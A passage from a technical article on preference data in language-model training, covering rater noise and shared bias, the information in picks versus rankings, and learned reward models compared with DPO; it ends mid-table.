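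The way a response appears on the screen can matter much more. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used a cost-saving feature on Compar:IA to test this. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site decided at random whether to generate a new response, which visitors watched being written, or to show a stored one almost at once. The 265 texts that visitors judged in both forms won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. A developer can avoid this error by showing all candidates in the same way.

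There is less evidence on fatigue and time pressure, and most of it comes from tasks other than choosing among responses. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. In the later batches, they agreed with each other less and more often gave the same label several times in a row, though the trend towards repetition was weak for one of them. People who checked AI suggestions for *Bias in the Loop* (2025) spent 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each later one.

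Fast raters aren't necessarily careless, though. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who took longer made more unnecessary corrections. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418, but leaving out the fastest rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones. These are correlations, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much worse picks get under a time limit.

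### What random noise costs

A simple model shows how much quality a noisy pick loses. Suppose that the true quality q of the responses to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater does not see q but forms an impression

$$s=q+\sigma z$$

where z is an independent standard normal error for each response and σ is the size of the noise. The rater picks the response with the highest s.

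Impressions have variance 1 + σ², so the best of N impressions averages m_N√(1 + σ²), where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Part of that high impression is luck. For normal variables, the expected quality of a response with impression s is s/(1 + σ²). Combining the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{picked}}]=\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

For four responses, m_N is 1.03. If σ = 1, so that the noise is as large as the real differences in quality, the chosen response averages 1.03/√2, or 0.73 standard deviations above a typical response. The noise removes 29% of the possible gain.

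We can roughly estimate realistic values of σ from how often raters agree. Two raters' impressions of the same response have correlation c = 1/(1 + σ²), and the raters prefer the same response in a pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. The probability that they pick the same response out of four has no such simple formula, but can be approximated numerically.

| Noise σ | Agreement on two responses (chance 50%) | Agreement on four responses (chance 25%) | Average quality of the pick among four |
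|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.03 |
| 0.58 | 77% | 61% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 67% | 46% | 0.73 |
| 1.41 | 61% | 38% | 0.59 |

By this conversion, the 60% agreement among Ziegler and colleagues on four responses implies about as much noise as the 77% that Ouyang and colleagues report for pairwise comparisons. The hired labelers' 38% to 46% agreement corresponds to a σ between 1 and 1.4. These values assume that all disagreement is independent noise around a single true quality for each response. Differences in taste would violate this assumption. So would shared mistakes, which make raters agree more often and therefore appear less noisy than they are.

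How much noise lowers the quality of the picks also depends on the kind of noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone who judges some items properly and labels the others at random. Two raters who pick at random 42% of the time and are otherwise perfect would agree on 67% of pairs, the same as raters with σ = 1, but their picks among four responses would average 0.59 instead of 0.73. Errors of impression mostly affect close calls, where a wrong pick is only slightly worse than the right one, while random labels are just as likely when one response is far better than the rest. A developer who knows only the agreement rate can't tell which kind of noise the raters have.

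### Three raters or a longer list?

Suppose a developer can pay for twelve readings of responses to one prompt. Three raters could each read the same four responses, and the developer could average their impressions. That divides the variance of the noise by three, so with σ = 1 the winner's average quality is

$$\frac{1.03}{\sqrt{1+1/3}}=0.89$$

Alternatively, one rater could read twelve different responses. The noise stays at σ = 1, but the expected maximum of twelve draws is 1.63, so the chosen response averages 1.63/√2, or 1.15. The longer list gives a better result because it includes better responses to choose from, and only one person has to read the prompt.

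This comparison assumes that σ is the same for twelve responses as for four. With twelve, a person may start to skim, or forget the third response by the time they reach the eleventh. The single rater keeps the advantage until σ reaches about 1.5, so a moderate increase in noise would not reverse the result. None of the studies above measured how noise grows with the length of the list. Ouyang and colleagues used lists of different lengths but did not report agreement separately for each length.

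The longer list also raises the N-fold limit from four to twelve, so a trick that fools the rater can spread faster. A developer with many prompts might prefer to use the twelve readings on three prompts with four responses each. The winners would average only 0.73, but the developer would have three of them to train on instead of one.

### Why shared bias does not average out

A wrong pick on one prompt does little harm if errors on other prompts offset it. Suppose raters pick the clearer of two explanations 55% of the time. After 100 picks, the observed share has a standard error of five percentage points, so the preference for clarity is easy to miss. After 10,000 picks, the standard error is half a point, and the preference is easy to detect. A policy trained on all the chosen responses moves towards clearer explanations, even though nearly half the picks favoured the less clear one.

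Noise still slows the policy's improvement. In the model above, winners chosen with σ = 1 have an average quality of 0.73 rather than 1.03, no matter how many prompts the developer collects. More prompts only make the direction of the change more certain.

If raters choose the more polished explanation 55% of the time when it is wrong, 10,000 picks establish that preference as firmly as they would a correct one. Suppose every rater's impression also includes a shared bias b, which is unrelated to quality and has standard deviation 0.5 across responses. With four responses and one rater with σ = 1, the winner's true quality averages 0.69, and the bias makes it look 0.17 better than it is on average. With very many raters, the quality rises to 0.92 and the bias to 0.23. In both cases the bias is a quarter as large as the gain in quality. Averaging over raters removes their individual noise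 but not the bias they share, so selection gets better at finding good responses and also at finding responses that appeal to the bias.

Checks based on agreement have the same weakness. Ziegler and colleagues report that Scale AI tested freelance labelers on examples where several trusted labelers had agreed, and removed the freelancers who did badly. Such a test can catch someone who clicks at random, but it treats any mistake the trusted labelers share as the correct answer.

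Raters can also share some of their errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement changes under stressful working conditions. If these changes are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act as noise. If they persist and push judgements in the same direction, averaging does not remove them. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 judgements is only as precise as the average of about ten independent ones. The paper presents the effect of stress on raters as a hypothesis to test, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking.

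Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that inconsistent raters can differ systematically from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who kept the inconsistent raters, assuming their noise was harmless, would have ended up with a more permissive standard.

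### Responses that divide raters

Independent noise can also favour certain responses if its size differs from one response to another. Zhao and colleagues study raters who follow the Luce choice rule but differ in their tastes. A rater's value for response y is r(y) + ε(y), where r is a common value and ε is a random deviation, drawn separately for each candidate. When the list of candidates is very long, each round of training on winners multiplies the probability of y in proportion to

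$$Q(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(y)+\varepsilon(y)}\right]=e^{r(y)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\varepsilon(y)}\right]$$

If ε has the same distribution for every response, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But if the deviations for y are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s(y), then

$$Q(y)=e^{r(y)+s(y)^2/2}$$

Disagreement among raters has the same effect as everyone valuing the response s²/2 more highly. The weight is exponential in the value, so a high value raises it more than an equally low value reduces it. If half the raters value a response at 2 and half at −2, the weights are 7.4 and 0.14, which average 3.8. A response that everyone values at 0 has a weight of 1.

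With four candidates, the bonus is smaller but still there. Suppose half of all raters value an answer full of jokes at 2, the other half value it at −2, and everyone values the other three, plain answers at 0. Raters who like the jokes pick that answer 71% of the time, and raters who dislike them pick it 4% of the time. On average it wins 38% of picks, more than an equal share of 25%, although its average value is the same as that of the plain answers. If all raters valued it 0.5 less, it would still win 31%. This happens because raters who dislike the answer can only pick something else, and they divide their picks among the three plain answers.

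The joking answer's advantage grows with the length of the list. Against one plain answer, it wins exactly half the time and gains nothing. While joking answers are rare, one round of picks multiplies their share by about 1.5 with four candidates, 2.5 with twelve and 3.8 with an unlimited number. So longer lists, which looked like the better use of twelve readings, also favour divisive responses more.

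Asking several raters about each prompt helps only if the developer combines their judgements in the right way. Averaging their values for each response would bring the joking answer back to 0, level with the others. If each rater voted for a favourite instead, the joking answer would still win, with half the votes to about a sixth for each plain answer.

Responses that divide raters, and so could produce this effect, are common in real data. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Length, formatting and refusals to answer were among the causes. Zhao and colleagues' result is mathematical and does not establish how large the effect is when people choose among a language model's responses. A divisive winner is also not always a mistake, since half the raters in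 the example got the answer they wanted. But fine-tuning on the winners gives everyone the same policy, including the half who dislike the jokes.

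## How much information is lost when only the winner is used?

When a person picks the best of four responses, the pick carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) If the person ranks all four, there are 4! = 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. With nine responses, the limits are about 3.2 bits for a pick and 18.5 for a ranking.

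| What the person names | Bits, four responses | Pairs settled, out of 6 | Bits, nine responses | Pairs settled, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best | 2.0 | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| The best and the worst | 3.6 | 5 | 6.2 | 15 |
| The full order | 4.6 | 6 | 18.5 | 36 |

All three tasks require the person to read the same prompt and the same responses. Ranking only adds comparisons. Finding the best of four responses takes three comparisons, and sorting all four takes up to five. With nine responses, the numbers are eight and 19, so a ranking yields almost six times as many bits for 2.4 times as many comparisons and no extra reading. If the person spends most of the time reading, a developer who asks only for the winner still pays for most of the work of a full ranking.

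Noise lowers these figures. Suppose a rater picks the best of four responses 60% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. The pick then carries only 0.4 bits of information about which response is best. Rankings lose information in the same way, since people also make mistakes when ordering the losers.

### Order, strength and acceptability

In the example of the four answers about the sky, the person picked B, the clear and correct one. That pick doesn't show how the losing answers compare, such as that the dense but correct answer A is better than the wrong answer C. A ranking would show this, but neither a pick nor a ranking shows whether B is slightly or vastly better than A, or whether B is good enough for a model to imitate.

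Losing information about whether the winner is acceptable can do the most harm. Suppose a parent asks a model how to store a fever medicine and how much of it to give a small child, and the model samples four answers to each question. The storage answers are all correct, and the rater picks the clearest. The dose answers all recommend too much, and the rater picks the one with the smallest overdose. Fine-tuning on winners gives both winners equal weight, and using the rater's choice directly as the reward reinforces both equally.

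A reward model trained on the picks can't distinguish the two cases either. Suppose the rater values the storage answers at 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the dose answers at −3, −4, −4 and −5. The Luce choice rule gives the best answer a 53% chance of winning in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between values within a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by shifting all of the reward model's scores so that responses written by labelers averaged 0. This gives the scale a zero point, but applying the same shift to every prompt doesn't identify which prompts had only bad responses.

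### What each kind of training keeps

If a person picks B from four sampled responses, A, B, C and D, fine-tuning the policy on B has the same effect whether the other three were excellent or nonsense. The softmax loss uses more of the information in the choice, because it trains the reward model to score B above each of the others, but it provides no information about how A, C and D compare.

InstructGPT's rankings gave a comparison for every pair of responses to a prompt, but these comparisons overlap heavily. Four responses make six pairs, and the six comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in several separate updates. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons from a prompt together.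 The reward model then processed each response only once, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better.

### What a ranking is worth to a reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed how well a reward model can learn from rankings. They assume that people rank K responses by repeated Luce choices, picking the best, setting it aside, picking the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For four responses, the three choices carry up to 2, 1.6 and 1 bits, so the full ranking carries at most 4.6 bits.

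A developer can fit the reward model to this product or, as with InstructGPT, split the ranking into pairs and treat each as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true reward if it is a weighted sum of known features of the response. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. Splitting into pairs loses some information because it ignores how the pairs depend on each other. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, fitting the whole ranking gave smaller errors than splitting it, and the difference was larger with nine responses per ranking than with four.

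The same model of choice shows how many picks a ranking replaces. Statisticians measure how precisely data determine an unknown value by its Fisher information. When the responses are equally good, a choice among m of them contributes 1 − 1/m, up to a common factor. A pick among four contributes 3/4, and a full ranking contributes

$$\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 1.92$$

so one ranking of four is worth about 2.6 picks. One ranking of nine is worth about 6.9. This assumes that people order the losers as carefully as they choose the winner, which is doubtful for long lists. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to have people compare no more than seven options. The 2.6 picks would also cover more prompts than one ranking does, which helps if the reward model has seen too few kinds of request.

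Picks become much less efficient when the developer needs the correct order of all the responses, including the bad ones. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, studied a person who repeatedly judges the same set of items with random errors. The goal is to order the items correctly, except where two of them differ in value by less than a tolerance ε. If V is the variance of the errors and P_min is the probability that the least successful item wins, the necessary number of judgements grows in proportion to

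$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for rankings}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for picks}$$

in the hardest cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. An item's place can only be learned from picks if it sometimes wins. If the worst of four responses wins 2% of the time, picks need on the order of 50 times as many judgements. Language-model developers rarely show people the same four responses hundreds of times, so this factor doesn't translate directly into labeling costs. A reward model can also learn about one bad response from similar ones on other prompts.

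The theoretical advantage of fitting whole rankings doesn't always appear in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots using a vision-language model as the judge. A setup that learned from rankings needed 182 calls to the judge, compared with 728 for one that learned from pairs, but its robots succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 89% for the pairs setup. With only five training runs per method, the difference in success rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

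### Do the losers improve the policy?

Researchers can study the value of losing responses without rater error by using tasks where a program can check the answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on correct responses with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that also uses the incorrect ones. GRPO works much like the direct-reward update described earlier. Both methods used about 860,000 maths problems and sampled four responses per problem from the current policy.

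Training on the losing responses as well as the winners improved results very little. A refined version of fine-tuning on winners raised a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 23.6% to 56.1% on three maths benchmarks, while GRPO, which also learns from the losing responses, reached 56.3%. A smaller Llama model reached 27.6% with fine-tuning on winners and 28.4% with GRPO. Fine-tuning on winners was ahead for roughly the first 100 rounds, but its responses lost variety faster and GRPO eventually overtook it. Using the losing responses badly was worse than ignoring them, as a simpler reinforcement learning method that gave every correct answer +1 and every incorrect one −1 reached only 53.9% with Qwen and 24.2% with Llama.

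A more recent experiment found a much larger gap. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of up to 100 counting problems with whole-number answers. Fine-tuning on winners used correct responses sampled once from the starting model, with the best settings from 27 trial runs. GRPO used a fixed recipe and still scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher on new problems, depending on the training set. On the set with the largest gap, GRPO scored 77.8%, while a single round of fine-tuning on winners scored 66.9%, no better than the starting model's 67.3%.

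Part of the gap came from stale samples rather than from leaving out the losing responses. When Chaudhry fine-tuned in three rounds, sampling from the updated policy each time, the score rose by 3.2 points, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO differed in more than its use of losers, including a higher learning rate and 300 refreshes of the samples, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Xiong and colleagues had kept sampling from the current policy and used far more problems, which may be why fine-tuning on winners worked so well for them.

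Chaudhry kept every correct response, so easy problems dominated the training set. With one of the problem sets, hard problems made up a third of the problems but only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. Human picks avoid this imbalance because each prompt has exactly one winner.

In training on pairs without a separate reward model, the quality of the winners also seems to matter more than that of the losers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of this kind. When they kept the winners fixed and changed the quality of the losers, performance changed little. When they kept the losers fixed and improved the winners, it rose consistently. Their theory helps to explain this. If π_w is the distribution of winners, π_l that of losers, and winners and losers are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the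 DPO loss is

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\rho(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1 and the losers are ordinary samples from the reference model, ρ and π_l cancel, leaving π_w. The policy is then trained toward the same target as it would be by fine-tuning on the winners.

These findings also suggest that naming the worst response helps less than the bit count implies. Xiong and colleagues mention several pipelines that keep only the top- and bottom-ranked responses to get cleaner pairs. According to Pan and colleagues, choosing pairs with a large contrast helps mainly because it tends to produce better winners. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which filtered out maths responses whose individual steps did not fit the verdict on the final answer, similarly found that filtering the correct responses mattered more than filtering the incorrect ones.

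### Strength of preference and written reasons

When two models improve on different prompts, counting wins may favour the one whose improvements are worth less. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the user. The other has slightly better wording on the remaining two, worth 0.2 units each, and so wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model the developer would prefer.

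More raters would not solve this. Under the Luce rule, the share of raters who choose a response indicates how strongly they prefer it. But nearly all raters would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with a typo, and nearly all would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two shares would be almost equal even though the stakes are very different.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. A pair made up of a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message got a high value, 6.34, while a pair of adequate definitions of "nuclear family" got 0.13. Labelers said the question made each comparison take only 6–10% longer.

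Training on these amounts cut the error in predicting people's stated amounts on new pairs by 56%, compared with training on wins and losses alone. Some of this improvement may come only from a better match of scale, since wins and losses contain no information about which units to use. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the resulting policies did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

A simpler label, such as "much better" or "slightly better", would also help a developer judge how much to trust a choice. In the repeat test described earlier, people were more likely to make the same choice again when they had called a response "much better".

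Written reasons could add information that a choice doesn't contain. For example, "C is wrong, because the sky is also blue far from the sea" identifies the mistake, and the lesson applies to other prompts. But writing takes longer than clicking, and none of the losses above can take a sentence of feedback directly as input. A study with a simulated audience, described later, trained on both reasons and choices.

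A checklist is an easier way to collect reasons. When evaluating InstructGPT, labelers gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. In principle, this could yield 13.8 bits per response, three times as much as ranking four responses. The actual amount was far lower because several of the problems on the checklist hardly ever occurred.

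### When none of the responses is acceptable

When every sampled response is unacceptable, a rater who has to pick a winner adds an unacceptable response to the training set. How often this happens depends on the policy. If 30% of its responses to a difficult prompt are acceptable, all four samples will be unacceptable 24% of the time. If only 10% are acceptable, this happens 66% of the time with four samples and 28% of the time with twelve.

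A "none is acceptable" option would prevent this. It raises the limit for a pick among four from 2 bits to only 2.3, but the developer would learn when not to train on the winner. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this information matters. When they raised the quality of both winners and losers but kept the difference between them constant, the trained policy improved, even though a record of which response won would be the same before and after the change.

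Experiments with program-checked answers support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Xiong and colleagues found that the simple +1/−1 method improved most when they removed prompts for which every response was wrong, which they attribute to misleading updates from those prompts. However, subtracting each prompt's average reward also cancels these updates, and it did not help. These experiments are also only loosely comparable to training on human picks, because when every response is wrong, the +1/−1 method pushes them all down, while a forced pick pushes one up.

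The option to reject every response removes the prompts on which the policy most needs to improve. Chaudhry's starting model produced no correct answer to five of the 100 problems in one set, even with 192 attempts each, so fine-tuning on winners could teach it nothing about those five. A developer could ask people to write good answers to such prompts. The option also depends on the rater recognising that all the responses are bad, so it doesn't help when the rater believes a confident mistake.

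### When the winner is enough

The order among bad responses matters little if the only goal is a policy that produces good ones. Alovisetti and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Saha and Gopalan, who measured mistakes by differences in e^u, where u is an item's value, instead of differences in u. Two bad items both have an e^u close to zero, so swapping them adds little error. By this measure, the number of picks needed grows only in proportion to the number of items, however rarely the worst one wins. The policies described earlier weight responses by the same kind of exponential, so they almost never produce very bad responses, whatever the order among them.

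Fine-tuning on winners can therefore work well when the developer has many prompts, keeps sampling from the current policy, and makes sure that the winners are acceptable. Xiong and colleagues trained roughly this way, using a program to check the answers. The case for collecting only picks is weaker when the developer uses them to train a reward model on a small set of prompts. That model may later have to score many kinds of bad responses, and a rater who has already read the responses can rank them with little extra effort. Neither picks nor rankings are enough when some prompts matter far more than others, as with the medicine dose, because the developer also needs to know how much is at stake.

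## What does a learned reward model add?

A reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from its network's pretraining and the picks in its training data. Its main benefit is that developers get far more training out of each pick.

### How many picks does a reward model save?

Ziegler and colleagues measured the saving in a test where they knew the true reward. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then trained a small policy to write continuations of book excerpts that the classifier rated positive. In one set of runs, the policy received the classifier's exact score for each of 2 million sampled continuations. In the others, a simulated labeler picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, and a reward model trained on those picks scored the policy's samples. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, the policy did nearly as well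 as it did with the classifier's exact scores.

That is one pick for every 33 to 100 sampled responses. Judging all 2 million responses four at a time would take 500,000 picks. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about 30 cents to compare two responses. At that price, 500,000 picks would cost $150,000, while 20,000 to 60,000 would cost $6,000 to $18,000. A product with enough users may get that many judgements for free, but most developers have to pay for them.

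The simulated labeler never made a mistake, and pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples, so the reward model's task was easy. But the comparison was strict, because the policy with direct access received exact scores, which carry more information than choices among responses.

The saving also depends on learning from people's picks on the task itself. Labelers preferred a policy trained using 5,000 human picks to the one trained on the review classifier for 77% of excerpts.

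### New responses and new prompts

A reward model lets a developer choose among far more responses than a person could read. Dubois and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each prompt and kept the one their reward model scored highest. People preferred these responses to those of text-davinci-003 in 50.7% of comparisons, compared with 44.3% for single responses from the same policy. Choosing among only 16 responses did just as well, at 51%. Sampling more responses produces better ones, but also more that the reward model scores too highly.

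It isn't clear how much the policy gains from training on extra prompts that have no human picks. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, nearly tripled the number of prompts by adding some that only the reward model had judged, and the resulting summaries barely improved. The new prompts also have to resemble those in the reward model's training data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained on different collections of prompts.

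### Many raters in one score

A reward model combines the judgements of everyone who supplied its training data. If a share p of raters prefers response B to response A, the pairwise loss is lowest when

$$r(x,B)-r(x,A)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.7, B scores 0.85 higher than A. The reward model ranks B first every time, while a randomly drawn rater would choose A three times in ten. In the earlier model of noisy picks with σ = 1, one rater's choice among four responses averages 0.73 standard deviations above a typical response. Choosing with a reward model that had learned the raters' average impression perfectly would raise that average to 1.03. Real reward models fall short of this because they also make errors.

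Dubois and colleagues found that an automatic judge can agree with a majority of people about as often as one person does. A single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, and GPT-4 with the best of several prompts agreed 68% of the time. GPT-4 was also more consistent, differing from the majority of its own repeated judgements about 10% of the time, while a person differed from the majority of other people 35% of the time. GPT-4 was a general model following instructions, not a reward model trained on picks. But a trained reward model is also consistent, because it normally gives the same response the same score.

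A single score also can't show whether people found a response mediocre or were split between loving and hating it, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models*. They report that raters agreed only about 63% of the time in a well-known Anthropic dataset. They also cite a proof that, when raters have different tastes, ordinary training on their pairwise choices in effect ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, not by how much people value them on average.

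Their own reward model samples many scores for each response. When several people had judged a response, these scores were more likely to form separate clusters if the people disagreed. A developer can then rank responses by the lower end of their scores. In the earlier example, this would put the answer full of jokes, which half the raters disliked, below the plain answers.

### Why reward models go stale

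A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from the responses that people judged. In Ziegler and colleagues' positive-tone task, the 5,000 picks covered 20,000 responses from the reference model. By a rough calculation, only about one of those responses would have resembled what the policy wrote after drifting 10 nats from the reference model.

Even so, new human choices made no visible difference on the style tasks. Labelers preferred the policy trained with new choices over the one trained without them 50% of the time for positive tone and 52% for vivid description. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the style in unfamiliar text.

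Fresh picks seemed to matter more for summaries, where both policies used 60,000 picks. On Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh picks 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. On news articles, they preferred it 65% of the time, according to the same table.

Both Reddit figures suggest that fresh data helps, but neither measures the benefit precisely. An automatic measure of word overlap with human-written summaries rose from 25.6 to 28.7 on the news articles, but only from 11.1 to 11.2 on Reddit. In another Reddit comparison, the policy trained with 60,000 picks lost 60% of the time to one trained with 30,000. Differences between training runs can evidently be as large as the benefit of fresh data.

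### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, starts from the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, which, as shown earlier, is proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the pairwise loss for reward models gives the DPO loss:

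$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The trained policy also serves as a reward model, which researchers call an *implicit reward model*. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began.

In the example of the four answers about the sky, choosing B gives three pairs, B against each of A, C and D. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of B and halved that of C. The difference in their scores is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers B. To raise this to 90%, the ratio of B's probability to C's must grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting value. If both answers are 100 tokens long, making each token of B about 12% more likely and each token of C about 10% less likely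 is enough.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) mentions that there is also no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward. However, DPO can learn from responses that another model wrote.

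Studies comparing DPO with PPO, which was trained using a separate reward model, have given mixed results. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO did better on a range of datasets when both methods used the same starting models and preference data. Malik and colleagues found a smaller difference. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and DPO raised this to 60.3. The best PPO run did slightly better, but most PPO runs with a reasonably good reward model ended up close to DPO.

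DPO works better when developers repeat it on fresh responses, but someone or something then has to judge those responses. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), a separate preference model judged them, and repeated DPO consistently beat DPO on fixed data. This result supports using fresh responses, but it does not show that developers can do without a separate judge.

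### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

In theory, a separate reward model need not help. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions, and training finds the best fit, then DPO gives the same policy as training a reward model and optimising against it. Sampling more responses and scoring them with the reward model adds no new information about what people prefer.

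In their experiments, however, using a reward model gave better results. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, starting with ordinary DPO on human comparisons. For the alternative, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the alternative had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a small fraction. A second pass of ordinary DPO over the data did not close the gap.

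Swamy and colleagues suggest that a good reward model is a simpler function than a good policy, and that neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the right turn at every point. A limited set of human choices may therefore be enough to train a good reward model but not enough to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple reward model.

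If this is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by limiting summaries to two words. The reward model then improved the win rate by only about one point. In a second test, they replaced preferences with a score for word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Predicting that score is in effect as hard as writing the reference summary, and the reward model gave no improvement.

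*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward model consistently judged responses less well than a separate reward model. One possible reason is that the implicit model has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), where an implicit reward model learned to judge answers without learning to generate them. The models had to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Generating such a cycle is much harder than recognising one. The implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the separate one, although its policy could not generate a single valid cycle.

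Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two models compute their scores. A separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, which reflects the response's meaning. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so raising the score of one wording can lower the score of a paraphrase. The researchers trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still always right, but the implicit one was right 2% of the time. When models trained on general chat were tested on a new subject, maths or code, the implicit ones did about as well as the separate ones or better.

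This challenges Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but not the gain they measured. Very short responses could help decide between the two explanations. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can fail even on one-token responses if the tokens are new to it, while Swamy and colleagues expect little difference when responses are that short. The test with two-word summaries doesn't settle the question, because most of the words were probably familiar from training.

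In theory, too, the better method depends on the case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which only a few of many features affect the reward, and a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. But when neither the policy nor the reward model can represent the truth exactly, DPO on fresh samples can beat both ordinary DPO and the two-stage method. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a method based on a separate reward model, warns that these results depend on deliberately simplified models.

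### Fine-tuning on winners compared with a reward model

DPO uses the losing responses, so these experiments can't show how training on a reward model compares with fine-tuning on winners alone. Dubois and colleagues ran the closest test. They fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, then sampled two responses from it for each of 10,000 new instructions. Crowdworkers picked the better response in each pair, and the team used these picks to train models in several ways. People then compared each model's responses to 805 test instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

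| Use of the human picks | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
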